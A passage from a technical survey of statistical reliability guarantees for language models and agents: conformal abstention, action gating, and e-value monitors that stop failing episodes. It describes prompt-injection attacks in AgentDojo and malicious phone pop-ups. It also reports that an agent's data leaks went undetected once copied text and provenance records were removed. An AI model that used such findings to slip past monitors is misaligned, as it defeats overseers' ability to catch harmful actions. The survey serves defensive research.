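Kotte attributes the low numbers mainly to the floor, but the procedure probably contributed too. It starts at the strictest threshold that lets through at least 20 calibration answers, and it stops at the first failure. With a 10% target, even if every answer is right, a threshold can pass only if it lets through at least 150 answers with Hoeffding's bound, 71 with Bernstein's, or 49 with the betting bound. If the strictest threshold lets through only 30, the procedure stops there without trying lower thresholds, some of which might have passed.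 The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger model with a lower μ would have a lower floor.

### New data and wrong labels

A calibrated threshold can stop working when the inputs change. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, moving, for example, from news articles to social media posts, or from trivia to questions people had typed into Google. The target was a loss of at most 10% among answers. The models exceeded it in 14 of 16 transfers, with losses of 19% to 100%, and abstained on nearly everything in the other two. Their base error rates on the new datasets were between 40% and 84%, so any method that met the target would have had to abstain on at least a third of the inputs.

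The thresholds may already have been unreliable before the dataset changed. At a 10% target, hardly any configuration outside the JSON task was certified, so most of these thresholds probably had no valid guarantee on the original dataset either. The transfers show that a threshold from one dataset is unsafe on a much harder one, but they don't show how much of the failure is due to the change of dataset.

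Kotte also adjusted the threshold after each answer, and the models again missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. However, the update rule as printed lowers the threshold after a wrong answer, which makes the model answer more often. In half of the transfers, the model ended up abstaining on at most 10% of inputs. The result is therefore weak evidence against adaptive methods in general. Another method, which receives the right label for every input and answers only while a running bound stays within the target, had no violations. An airline would rarely have such labels, and they would arrive too late to prevent the first wrong answers after a sudden change.

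Wrong labels can break a guarantee even when the data distribution doesn't shift. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied models that translate questions into database queries. The usual benchmark accepts a query if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database, so a query with a different meaning can pass by coincidence. The researchers used these labels to calibrate abstention so that at most 10% of all questions would receive a wrong answer. Two human experts put the rate at 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another. Comparing the queries on several databases was stricter but not much more accurate. The experts judged 15% to 18% of the answers that passed this test to be wrong, and only about 37% of the answers that failed it.

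### Groups hidden by the average

An agent can meet its target on average and still fail on most requests of one kind, such as bookings with an infant. A change in the mix of requests can also invalidate the average guarantee. Suppose the airline's agent gets 5% of answers about domestic flights wrong and 55% of those about international flights. If 10% of requests are about international flights, the overall error rate is 10%. If that share rises to 30%, the overall rate doubles to 20%, although the agent's error rate on each type of flight hasn't changed.

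*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single threshold exceeded the target for some group in up to 47% of trials. The paper's method arranges the groups in a tree, for example by subject and then by difficulty, and calibrates a threshold for each. It divides δ by the number of groups so that all the guarantees hold together, and applies the threshold of the most specific group first.

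On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of the three models then had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of these two models abstained on every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the target in its worst group. The tested version also reuses calibration data between levels of the tree, which weakens the guarantee by less than one point on average but by up to 34 points in the worst case. Using separate data for each level keeps the full guarantee but leaves less data for each.

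Small groups are the main obstacle to guaranteeing reliability for each group. With α and δ both at 10%, certifying one group with the Clopper-Pearson bound takes 22 answers without an error, and certifying five together takes 38 from each. A group's guarantee can also hold just because the model abstains on every input in that group. Developers who don't know the relevant groups can use methods that adapt to the difficulty of each input. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, note that one such method controls the loss for each kind of input only approximately, and that this control applies to all requests rather than to the answers given.

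### Sets of answers and filtered texts

Abstaining can waste output that is partly right. Two methods from 2024 instead return something weaker than a single full answer. In *conformal language modeling*, Quach and colleagues sample several answers and calibrate when to stop sampling and which answers to discard. In *conformal factuality*, Mohri and Hashimoto split a text into separate claims and remove those with low confidence.

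| Method | Output | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conformal language modeling | A set of answers | At least 1 − α of sets contain an acceptable answer |
| Conformal factuality | A text without its doubtful claims | At most α of texts contain a false claim |
| Conformal risk control with abstention | One answer or none | At most α of all requests receive a wrong answer |
| Control of the error rate among answers | One answer or none | At most α of the answers given are wrong |

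A user given a set of answers still has to find the good one. Removing claims can make a text useless, particularly a mathematical solution whose later steps depend on the missing ones, and if the filter removes everything, the empty text counts as true. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, therefore keep or reject whole responses. They multiply the confidence scores of a response's claims and accept the response if the product reaches a calibrated threshold. Ten claims with a score of 0.95 each give a product of 0.60. The model can always abstain, and abstaining counts as error-free. For biographies and mathematics problems, this method produced more useful responses than filtering at the same target. The practical version of the guarantee covers choices among a fixed number of sampled responses. It approaches a guarantee for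 the model's full range of responses only as the calibration set grows.

*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) builds sets of answers without access to the model's internal probabilities. The method asks each question several times, for example ten, ranks the different answers by frequency, and uses the calibration set to decide how many of the top answers to include. If the model may not have produced any acceptable answer, the method raises a flag, and the guarantee counts the flag as a success. If calibration requires two answers but the model gave the same answer all ten times, the method raises the flag even if that answer is right, because there is no second answer to include.

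Mouzouni also reports a *reliability level*, roughly the share of calibration questions where the most frequent answer is acceptable. It ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The level is essentially a measured accuracy, and Mouzouni adds a Clopper-Pearson lower bound for users who need a guarantee.

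Despite the paper's title, its experiments cover only models that answer in a single turn. An agent that changes bookings has to abstain before it acts, because declining to answer afterwards does not restore a cancelled ticket. Calibrating the agent's actions rather than its final answer addresses this problem.

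## Guaranteeing the actions of robots and software agents

Unlike a wrong answer to a question, a wrong action changes what the agent meets next. If the airline's agent cancels the wrong ticket, every later step of that episode starts from a database without the ticket, and the airline may be unable to restore it at the old fare. Calibration assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. This assumption is doubtful within an episode, because each situation depends on the agent's earlier actions. It can also fail between episodes. If the airline retrains its agent to offer refunds more often, the retraining itself makes the old calibration data unrepresentative, because they contain few refunds.

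### Asking a person which option to take

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system that applies conformal prediction to a robot's choice of its next action. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter. A language model proposes several next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each letter is its confidence in that option. The system uses a calibrated threshold to select a set of options. If the set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person, who picks the right option or stops the robot if the set doesn't contain it.

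If the person always answers correctly, the robot fails only when the right option is missing from the set. A bound on how often this happens therefore also bounds the share of failed tasks.

Each step of a longer task adds another chance to miss the right option, so calibrating each step separately would not be enough. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one calibration case. They score it by the lowest confidence that the model gave to the right option at any step. The usual conformal rule turns these scores into a threshold. If the model's lowest confidence in the right option on a new task reaches the threshold, its confidence in the right option at every other step does too. This lets the robot apply the threshold one step at a time, without knowing what comes later.

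The calibration tasks contain only situations that follow correct actions. This is enough because, as long as the set of options includes the right one, either the robot or the person chooses it, and the next situation again follows a correct action. Once the right option is missing, the task counts as a failure, so the guarantee doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

The researchers used 400 calibration scenarios and a failure probability δ of 1%, so the robot has to calibrate for a success rate of about 89% to guarantee 85%. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo met the chosen success rates with 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with. The amount of help matters because a robot that asks for help at every step would meet any target. *LBAP* (2024) describes KnowNo as mainly a way to evaluate such robots, with a basic method as a baseline, and adds an estimate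 of whether each action is feasible.

The guarantee assumes that the person's help is always correct, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. The guarantee also covers only the plan, so the robot can choose the right bowl and then drop it.

### When a new policy changes its own data

KnowNo leaves the language model unchanged, whereas training an agent changes which situations it reaches. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides whether to accept a cheap model's answer, accept an expensive model's answer or try another round. During training, they weighted the data to correct for differences between the policy that produced it and the policy they were improving. They then calibrated the final policy on fresh questions, so its guarantee does not depend on those corrections. On two question-answering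 benchmarks, the method cut costs by up to 30% while meeting its reliability target.

Fresh calibration requires running the new policy, which is harmless if the worst outcome is a wrong answer in a test. An airline would not want to calibrate a refund agent by letting it issue thousands of wrong refunds. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead start with data from an older policy whose risk the user already accepts. They limit how far the new policy can depart from this *safe policy* by capping the probability of each action a at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

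π_β(a) ∝ min( π_new(a), β · π_safe(a) ).

A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the new policy. Suppose a passenger's flight is cancelled, and the airline's agent can offer a later flight, a voucher or a seat on a partner airline. Offering the partner seat breaks the airline's rules in 30% of cases, and the other options never do. The table shows the effect of different caps.

| Cap β | Later flight | Voucher | Partner seat | True failure rate | Corrected estimate |
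| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 (safe policy) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 3.6 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 31% | 9.3% | 9.9% |
| 12 (new policy) | 20% | 20% | 60% | 18.0% | 19.0% |

The developer can estimate the unknown failure rates from the safe policy's records. Suppose these contain 1,000 episodes, including 50 partner seats, of which 15 broke the rules. Each episode gets a weight equal to the capped policy's probability for its action divided by the safe policy's. For β = 2, a partner seat has a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, so the 15 failures count as 60. As in conformal risk control, the method then adds one imaginary failure, here with the largest possible weight, 4, which makes the estimate 64/1,004, or 6.4%.

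With a 10% target, the method raises β from its lowest value and stops at about 3.6, before the estimate first exceeds the target. To apply this cap, the agent draws proposals from the new policy. It accepts every later flight or voucher but only 30% of partner seats, and draws again after a rejection. The weights depend only on the agent's own probabilities, so the developer does not need to model how customers or partner airlines will respond.

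### A guarantee for losses that rise and fall

Conformal risk control requires that a stricter setting never increase the loss. A lower β may not satisfy this, because the new policy can be safer than the old one in some respects. Prinster and colleagues therefore first prove a theorem for losses that can rise and fall as a setting λ becomes stricter. Their rule chooses the most permissive λ for which the corrected average loss is at most α, both there and at every stricter setting. The cases must be exchangeable and the loss bounded, and the strictest setting must always keep the loss within α. If a change in λ changes the loss by at most K times as much, and replacing one calibration case moves the chosen λ by at most ε on average, then

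expected loss on a new case ≤ α + K · ε.

As in the proof for conformal risk control, the actual setting is at least as strict as the ideal one, so the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. However, the actual setting depends on which of the n + 1 cases is the new one, so it could be particularly bad for that case. The stability condition limits how much the setting can vary with the choice of new case, and K converts that variation into loss.

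For the cap on a policy, the corresponding bound is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case is replaced. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 11.8%. K disappears because changing β by 1% changes the probability of any action by at most about 1%. The developer therefore does not have to assume that the environment responds smoothly. Stability still matters, though. One more failure among the airline's 1,000 episodes would lower the highest permitted cap by about 8%.

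Prinster and colleagues tested the first theorem on a filter that removes doubtful claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's medical answers. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false, which can rise when a stricter filter removes true claims. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed within every target, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as earlier methods.

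They tested the cap on policies in three other settings:

- A learner chose which records to train on next, from datasets about robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare. With a 20% target, the cap kept violations of an artificial constraint within the target. In some cases the learner's predictions were also more accurate than without the cap.
- A language model with 14 million weights proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a synthetic imitation of molecular design. Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Targets above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.
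- In a two-dimensional optimisation problem with a 40% target, a standard method exceeded the target at all three settings tried, while the capped version stayed below it.

These targets are much looser than an airline would accept. The assumption most likely to fail is that the weights are exact. It already failed in the experiments, where the researchers approximated the weights because computing them exactly requires an infeasible sum over every order in which the data could have arrived. Long episodes would make the problem worse. If a new policy is twice as likely as the safe one to take each of 20 actions in an episode, that episode's weight is about a million before any cap, and it would dominate the estimate. The method also assumes that the requests do not change, and its guarantee applies to the average over all requests.

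### Harmful actions on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phones. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, given the user's goal and the current screen. The system executes actions whose score is within a calibrated threshold and passes the others to a second model, which can cancel them, ask the user to confirm them or tell the agent to reconsider. Both models treat text on the screen as untrusted evidence, to keep a malicious pop-up from replacing the user's goal.

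The unit of the guarantee is one proposed action, and the loss is 1 if the system executes a harmful action. With a 5% target, the system executed 90% of 1,075 held-out actions, and 2.42% of all held-out actions were harmful and executed. In another comparison at the same threshold, the system executed 93% of actions, but the harm rate was 5.67%, above the target. This may be because the second model released some rejected actions, nearly all of them harmful.

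Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 tasks in which the user's request is harmful, the screen contains a malicious instruction or the agent is likely to make a dangerous mistake. On these tasks, 4.37% of steps were both harmful and executed with the safeguard, compared with 3.58% for the same base agent without it. The safeguarded agent executed 80% of steps, and the base agent executed 44%. The paper calls this share the "Goal Achievement Rate", but it does not measure whether the agent achieved the goal. Among executed steps, the reported harm rate was 5.3% with the safeguard and 6.4% without it. The guarantee does not cover these tasks, because the calibration data came from a different set. On another benchmark, MobileRisk, CORA detected 76% of risky cases but also flagged 54% of safe ones.

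Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail, because steps in the same episode are correlated and blocking one action changes the screens that follow. Feng and colleagues keep all steps of an episode in the same part of the data, which prevents leakage between calibration and testing but does not make the steps exchangeable.

A valid guarantee for each action can still be weak for a whole task. If each action has a 5% chance of being harmful and executed, independently of the others, 64% of 20-step episodes contain at least one executed harmful action. A whole action can also be too large a unit for a guarantee. For example, text from an untrusted web page may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold and risk target for each type of argument in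 a tool call. In tests with six language models on two benchmarks of attacks, this method met its targets more consistently than the alternatives.

### Harm from combinations of actions

Actions that look harmless individually can cause harm together. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. The method bounds the probability that any harm from a predefined list occurs before a gate stops the episode. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates over an agent's whole path, from the prompt and tool calls to the final answer.

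The gate scores each proposed action and ends the episode at the first score above a threshold. A *ledger* records harmful events among the actions executed so far. To calibrate the threshold, the researchers replay logged episodes and check whether harm occurred in each one before the gate would have stopped it. A higher threshold lets an episode run longer, and harm stays in the ledger once recorded, so raising the threshold can never reduce the loss. Ordinary conformal risk control then applies, however strongly the steps within an episode depend on each other.

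This also avoids the problem of a policy that changes its own data, because the gate does nothing until it stops the agent. Up to that point, the log shows what the agent would have done with the gate in place. This would not hold if the gate gave warnings or asked the agent to try again, as CORA does.

The data come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent performs ordinary tasks while tool results may contain an attacker's instructions. Yu and colleagues used 984 episodes from each of two Qwen models with 14 billion weights. Without a gate, harm occurred in 13.3% of episodes for Qwen2.5 and 22.5% for Qwen3. A gate calibrated on the share of harmful steps may not reduce the share of episodes with harm. With a 5% target, Qwen2.5's harmful-step rate was 2.7%, but harm still occurred in 13.3% of episodes, the same as without a gate.

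With a 5% harm target for whole episodes, G-CARB reduced harm to 3.5% for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3, averaged over 200 splits of the data. It did this by stopping about 52% of Qwen2.5's episodes and 99% of Qwen3's, so Qwen3 met the target but completed almost no episodes.

A gate that cannot tell harmful episodes from harmless ones must prevent some harmless actions to keep harm low. Suppose a share p of episodes would end in a harmful action, and the rest in a harmless one that looks the same to the gate. Yu and colleagues prove that to keep the share of episodes ending in harm at or below α, the gate must prevent at least a share 1 − α/p of the harmless actions. For p = 13.3% and α = 5%, this minimum is 62%.

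G-CARB is meant to distinguish such cases. It traces how private data reach an outgoing action and gives the gate only the records on that path. On AgentDojo, selecting the same number of records at random worked about as well. Selecting them by path worked better in a test the researchers built from 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless episodes. G-CARB stopped every leak and none of the harmless episodes, while a gate given random records stopped two thirds of the harmless ones.

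The assumption that future episodes resemble the logged ones is the most likely to fail, because attackers can adapt to the gate. Another constructed test kept the threshold fixed but removed both the exact copied text and the records of where the data came from. The gate then found none of the leaks, and harm returned to 50%, its level without the gate.

### Agents, environments and labels

The experiments used small or older models in simulators, laboratories and benchmarks, so they don't show how well the methods work for the strongest current agents with real customers.

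| Method | Unit of the guarantee | Environment | Source of the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KnowNo | Whole task, with help | Simulated and real robots | Researchers mark the right option |
| Conformal policy control | One action or proposal, on average | Synthetic and tabular problems | A known constraint function |
| CORA | One proposed phone action | Sandboxed phone apps | People and a language model |
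| G-CARB | Whole episode until the gate stops it | Logged AgentDojo episodes | Fixed rules applied to the log |

The theorems take these labels as given. CORA's automated judge, a Qwen-3 model, agreed well with people on a held-out sample. However, two of its three prompts instruct it to answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient, which makes it more likely to miss harm and less likely to report it falsely. G-CARB's rules match exact copies of marked private data, so they can miss a paraphrased secret, and nobody has independently checked their error rate.

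Very low targets also require many labels. The corrected average in conformal risk control is never below 1/(n + 1), so a target of one harmful episode in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 labelled episodes. An airline can easily label some harms from its database, such as a refund to the wrong account. But if its agent gives a customer false advice about a visa, the database may show a correct booking, and someone has to read the conversation to find the harm.

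## Stopping a failing agent early with a controlled rate of false alarms

Most failing episodes do no lasting harm, but they cost money and waste the customer's time. If the airline's agent has spent ten steps looking for a reservation under the wrong name, an employee should probably take over. Developers detect such episodes with a *verifier*, a program or model that scores the episode after every step, usually by estimating its probability of success. They then choose how low the score may fall before the system stops the agent. A *false alarm* stops an episode that would have succeeded, and a *missed failure* is a failing episode that runs to its end. The *power* of a monitor is the share of failing episodes that it stops.

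### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

Suppose a single check wrongly stops 5% of successful episodes. If the system checks after each of ten steps and the checks err independently, it will wrongly stop about 40% of them. Real checks are not independent, so the total depends on how much their false alarms overlap, as it does with mistakes at single steps. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove that if every check has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of a false alarm, whatever happened before, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

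Scientists make the same mistake when they test their data after every new batch and stop once the result is significant. Statisticians have warned against this since the 1940s. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

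Even when the verifier's probabilities are accurate and it checks each episode only once, stopping episodes with a low probability of success can stop many that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an agent that rarely succeeds. Out of 100,000 episodes, the verifier accurately gives 99,000 a 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 a 50% chance, so 495 episodes in the large group succeed and 500 in the small one. A developer who stops every episode with less than a 1% chance of success loses 495 of the 995 successes, or about half.

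### A fair bet

A hypothetical gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the episode will fail. She can never lose more than she has. If the episode is going to succeed, the bets are fair and her capital is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next bet equals its current value.

*Ville's inequality* (1939) implies that her capital then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. To see why, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has 20. No stopping rule makes fair bets profitable, so her expected final capital is at most 1. If she reaches 20 with probability p, that expectation is at least 20p, so p is at most 1/20. More generally, the capital reaches 1/α with probability at most α, however long the episode lasts and however often anyone checks. Statisticians call the capital at any given time an *e-value*, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most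 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

Suppose the verifier marks each step as good or bad, and that 10% of steps are bad in successful episodes and 40% in failing ones. The gambler can multiply her capital by 0.4/0.1 = 4 after a bad step and by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 after a good one. In a successful episode, the expected factor is 0.1 · 4 + 0.9 · 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. After the marks bad, good, bad, bad, her capital is 4, 2.7, 10.7 and 42.7. It passes 20 at the fourth step, so the system stops the agent there. In a failing episode, reaching 20 typically takes about ten steps. This example assumes independent steps, but the bet remains fair for dependent ones if the factors use the probability of each mark given all earlier marks.

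The threshold of 1/α is conservative because the proof treats the gambler as if she ended with either exactly 20 or nothing. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives lower thresholds for tests with a limited number of steps.

### How E-valuator works

Sadhuka and colleagues use this idea to build a monitor for any verifier. The hypothesis under test is that the episode will succeed, and the alternative is that it will fail. Let p₁ be the probability density of the verifier's scores in successful episodes, and p₀ their density in failing ones. After t steps with scores S₁ to S_t, the test statistic is the *density ratio*

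M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t).

In the example with good and bad steps, this ratio is the gambler's capital. It is also *log-optimal*, which means that no other fair bet has a higher expected logarithm of capital in a failing episode. The logarithm is a suitable measure because gains multiply from step to step. For a single bet, we can prove log-optimality by writing the payoff of any fair bet as q/p₁ for some density q. In a failing episode, ln(p₀/p₁) exceeds ln(q/p₁) on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p₀‖q), which is never negative.

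Developers do not know the two densities, but they can estimate the ratio with ordinary classifiers. For each t, Sadhuka and colleagues train a logistic regression that predicts the probability g of success from the first t scores. If π is the share of all episodes that succeed, Bayes' rule gives

M_t = (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π).

If 80% of episodes succeed, M_t reaches 20 when g falls to one in six.

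An estimated ratio is not exactly a fair bet, so the threshold of 1/α loses its guarantee. E-valuator sets the threshold from data instead:

1. Split the labelled episodes in half, and train the classifiers on one half.
2. For each of the n successful episodes in the other half, record the highest value that M_t reached at any step.
3. Sort these maxima and use the k-th smallest as the threshold. Here k is the smallest number for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability at most δ.
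4. In use, stop the agent at the first step where M_t exceeds the threshold.

The method uses only the maximum from each episode, as KnowNo uses only the lowest confidence, so the guarantee covers all the checks in an episode regardless of how the steps depend on each other. The threshold is too low only if at least k of the n maxima fall below the true (1 − α)-quantile, and k is chosen so that this happens with probability at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the monitor stops at most a fraction α of successful episodes.

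Since k cannot exceed n, the method needs (1 − α)^n ≤ δ. For α = δ = 0.05, n must be at least 59 successful episodes, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. The rule of three gives about the same number for a test that certifies a 5% error rate by observing no errors. With 59 successful episodes, the threshold is the highest of the maxima, and with 200 successful episodes it is the fifth highest. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the developer needs about 200 labelled episodes in total, half of them for the classifiers. The episodes should come from different tasks, because *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that counting repeated attempts at one task as independent makes the certificate too optimistic.

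The false-alarm guarantee comes entirely from the calibrated threshold and would hold for any statistic, including the verifier's raw score. The betting theory matters for statistical power, the chance of detecting a failing agent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that such thresholds and their minimum sample sizes are older than language-model monitoring.

### False alarms, power and savings

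Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with three agents and six datasets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and the third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasons step by step. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the tool-using agents, and a model trained to grade reasoning steps scored Claude Sonnet 4. They calibrated E-valuator on 20% of each dataset and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

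E-valuator's false alarm rate stayed within the target on all six datasets. Among methods that met the target, it had or tied for the highest power. The table shows the results for a 40% target on HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop when the raw score falls below α | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated density ratio with a randomised form of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
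| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

An airline would be unlikely to accept a monitor that interrupts 31% of successful bookings. The methods in the last two rows also use different shares of the allowed false alarm rate, so the gap in power between them overstates the benefit of the density ratio.

By stopping failing episodes early, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy with 80% of the tokens on one dataset. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 57% to 49% with 84% of the tokens, while three of the other methods needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. But skipping 16% of the problems at random would also save 16% of the tokens and leave accuracy at about 48%. Early stopping is more useful if the developer uses the saved tokens for new attempts or hands the stopped episodes to a person,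 but these experiments did not test that.

An independent comparison found less benefit from the density ratio. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold on the verifier's raw score and compared it with E-valuator on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The two methods had similar power, with E-valuator better on one of the two conversation datasets and worse on the other. On the mathematics problems, the simple threshold caught failures after about half of the steps on average, and E-valuator caught them much later. This average covers only the failures that each method caught, so a method that catches additional failures late appears slower. With the threshold 1/α, E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% for one of the two models, as expected when the bet is only approximately fair.

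### Weak verifiers

If the verifier's scores have the same distribution in successful and failing episodes, the true density ratio is always 1, and the test still controls false alarms but detects failures no better than chance. The verifiers in the E-valuator experiments were not much better than this. Given one successful and one failing episode, they scored the successful one higher only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. Schirmer and colleagues found that a better signal catches more failures. With a false alarm target of about 30%, monitors that used a trained verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while monitors that used the model's own token probabilities caught about half.

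In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a linear classifier to predict from the internal activations of the agent's language model whether an episode would fail. The classifier runs after each of the first six rounds. The researchers searched 46,656 ways of dividing the permitted false alarms among these six checks. They tested three small models on a crafting game and a simulated web shop. With a false alarm target of 10%, the best results in the two environments saved 60% and 55% of the tokens. In one case with a 5% target, stopping based on activations saved 42% of the tokens, compared with 10% for stopping based on the agent's visible behaviour.

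These error rates are measured and carry no guarantee. To guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1%, the developer has to test the finished monitor on at least 299 new successful episodes. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an API usually do not provide.

### Missed failures

A monitor with a low false alarm rate can still miss many failures, and a large share of its alarms can still be false. Suppose 100 of the airline's 1,000 requests are going to fail, and a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate catches half of them. It correctly stops 50 episodes and wrongly stops 45 of the 900 that would have succeeded, so nearly half of its alarms are false.

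Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses bounds missed failures instead of false alarms. The swapped test clears an episode once there is strong evidence that it will succeed, and it mistakenly clears at most a share α of failing episodes. But it can't flag an uncleared episode until the episode ends, which is too late to save any steps. Schirmer and colleagues keep the usual alarm and calibrate its threshold on failing episodes, so that it misses at most a chosen share of them. This still allows early alarms, but in their tests a low rate of missed failures came with many false alarms, and only a better verifier can reduce both.

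Cho and Sun study systems that repeatedly revise an answer until a checker's score is good enough to release it. They test the hypothesis that the system cannot solve the task, and release an answer only when the evidence against this hypothesis reaches 1/α. To measure the evidence, they compare each score with the scores of a pool of wrong answers that had scored unusually well. The system then releases an answer for at most a share α of the tasks it cannot solve. The proof assumes that wrong answers in use score no better, in a statistical sense, than those in the pool, but it does not need exchangeability. The bound does not cover wrong answers to tasks that the system could have solved.

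In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on both false alarms and missed failures. Their method learns readable rules, for example about repeated actions and failed tool calls, and bets on how often these rules apply. It requires only that successful episodes be exchangeable with each other and that failing episodes be exchangeable with each other. It can use the same episodes to learn the rules and set the threshold, provided that replacing some training episodes barely changes the monitor's behaviour.

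In a test on a coding agent built on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens and stopped 29 of 98 failing episodes and 3 of 22 successful ones. With so few successes, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 32% at 95% confidence. The theorem guarantees little with only 34 successful and 146 failing training episodes. Even if the training is perfectly stable, its simplified bounds exceed 35% for false alarms and 70% for missed failures.

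### When calibration and use differ

All the calibrated thresholds assume that episodes in deployment resemble those in the calibration set. *RESCUE* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 26.5% for a robot monitor that the researchers had calibrated to a 5% rate on validation data. Failing episodes also often last longer than successful ones, which can make a monitor seem better at telling them apart than it is. A signal based on the number of steps since the robot last made progress ranked failing episodes above successful ones 98% of the time, but only 64% after a correction for length. Calibration can also fail when the agent changes, as it does for the predictors examined in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026).

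A new model, a changed booking tool or a different mix of customers could make the airline's threshold wrong. The same betting argument can detect such changes if the gambler bets, across many requests, against the claim that the system still works as it did during calibration. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) uses a monitor of this kind for language models that look up documents. In replayed sequences of up to 5,000 queries with a 5% false alarm limit, the monitor raised an alarm in all 210 sequences with a harmful change and in none of the 240 others. An alarm shows that the old threshold may no longer be valid, but setting a new one requires fresh labelled episodes.

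## Correcting errors by voting on every step

Stopping a failing episode saves money but leaves the customer without a booking. Another approach is to attempt each step several times and keep the most common answer, which corrects many mistakes before they affect later steps. The theory behind this is older than language models and also shows when repetition stops helping.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

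In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a circuit can compute reliably if each of its gates sometimes gives the wrong output. He guessed that it can, because animal brains perform long computations with unreliable cells. His construction uses three copies of a circuit and sends their outputs to a gate that returns the majority value, but this gate also makes mistakes.

Suppose each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the majority gate errs with probability ε. At least two of the three copies are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The final output is wrong if most copies are wrong and the gate works, or if most copies are right and the gate fails. Together these have probability

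ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

With p = 10% and ε = 1%, the error rate falls to 3.7%. Tripling again reduces the rate to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it to about 1.03%. It cannot fall below 1%, because the output is no more reliable than the last gate.

Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a short proof that the method fails completely once ε reaches 1/6. Each round changes the error rate by (1 − 2p) times

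(1 − 2ε)p² − (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

The error rate can fall only if this quadratic is negative for some p below one half. That requires two real roots, which exist only if ε is less than 1/6, or about 17%.

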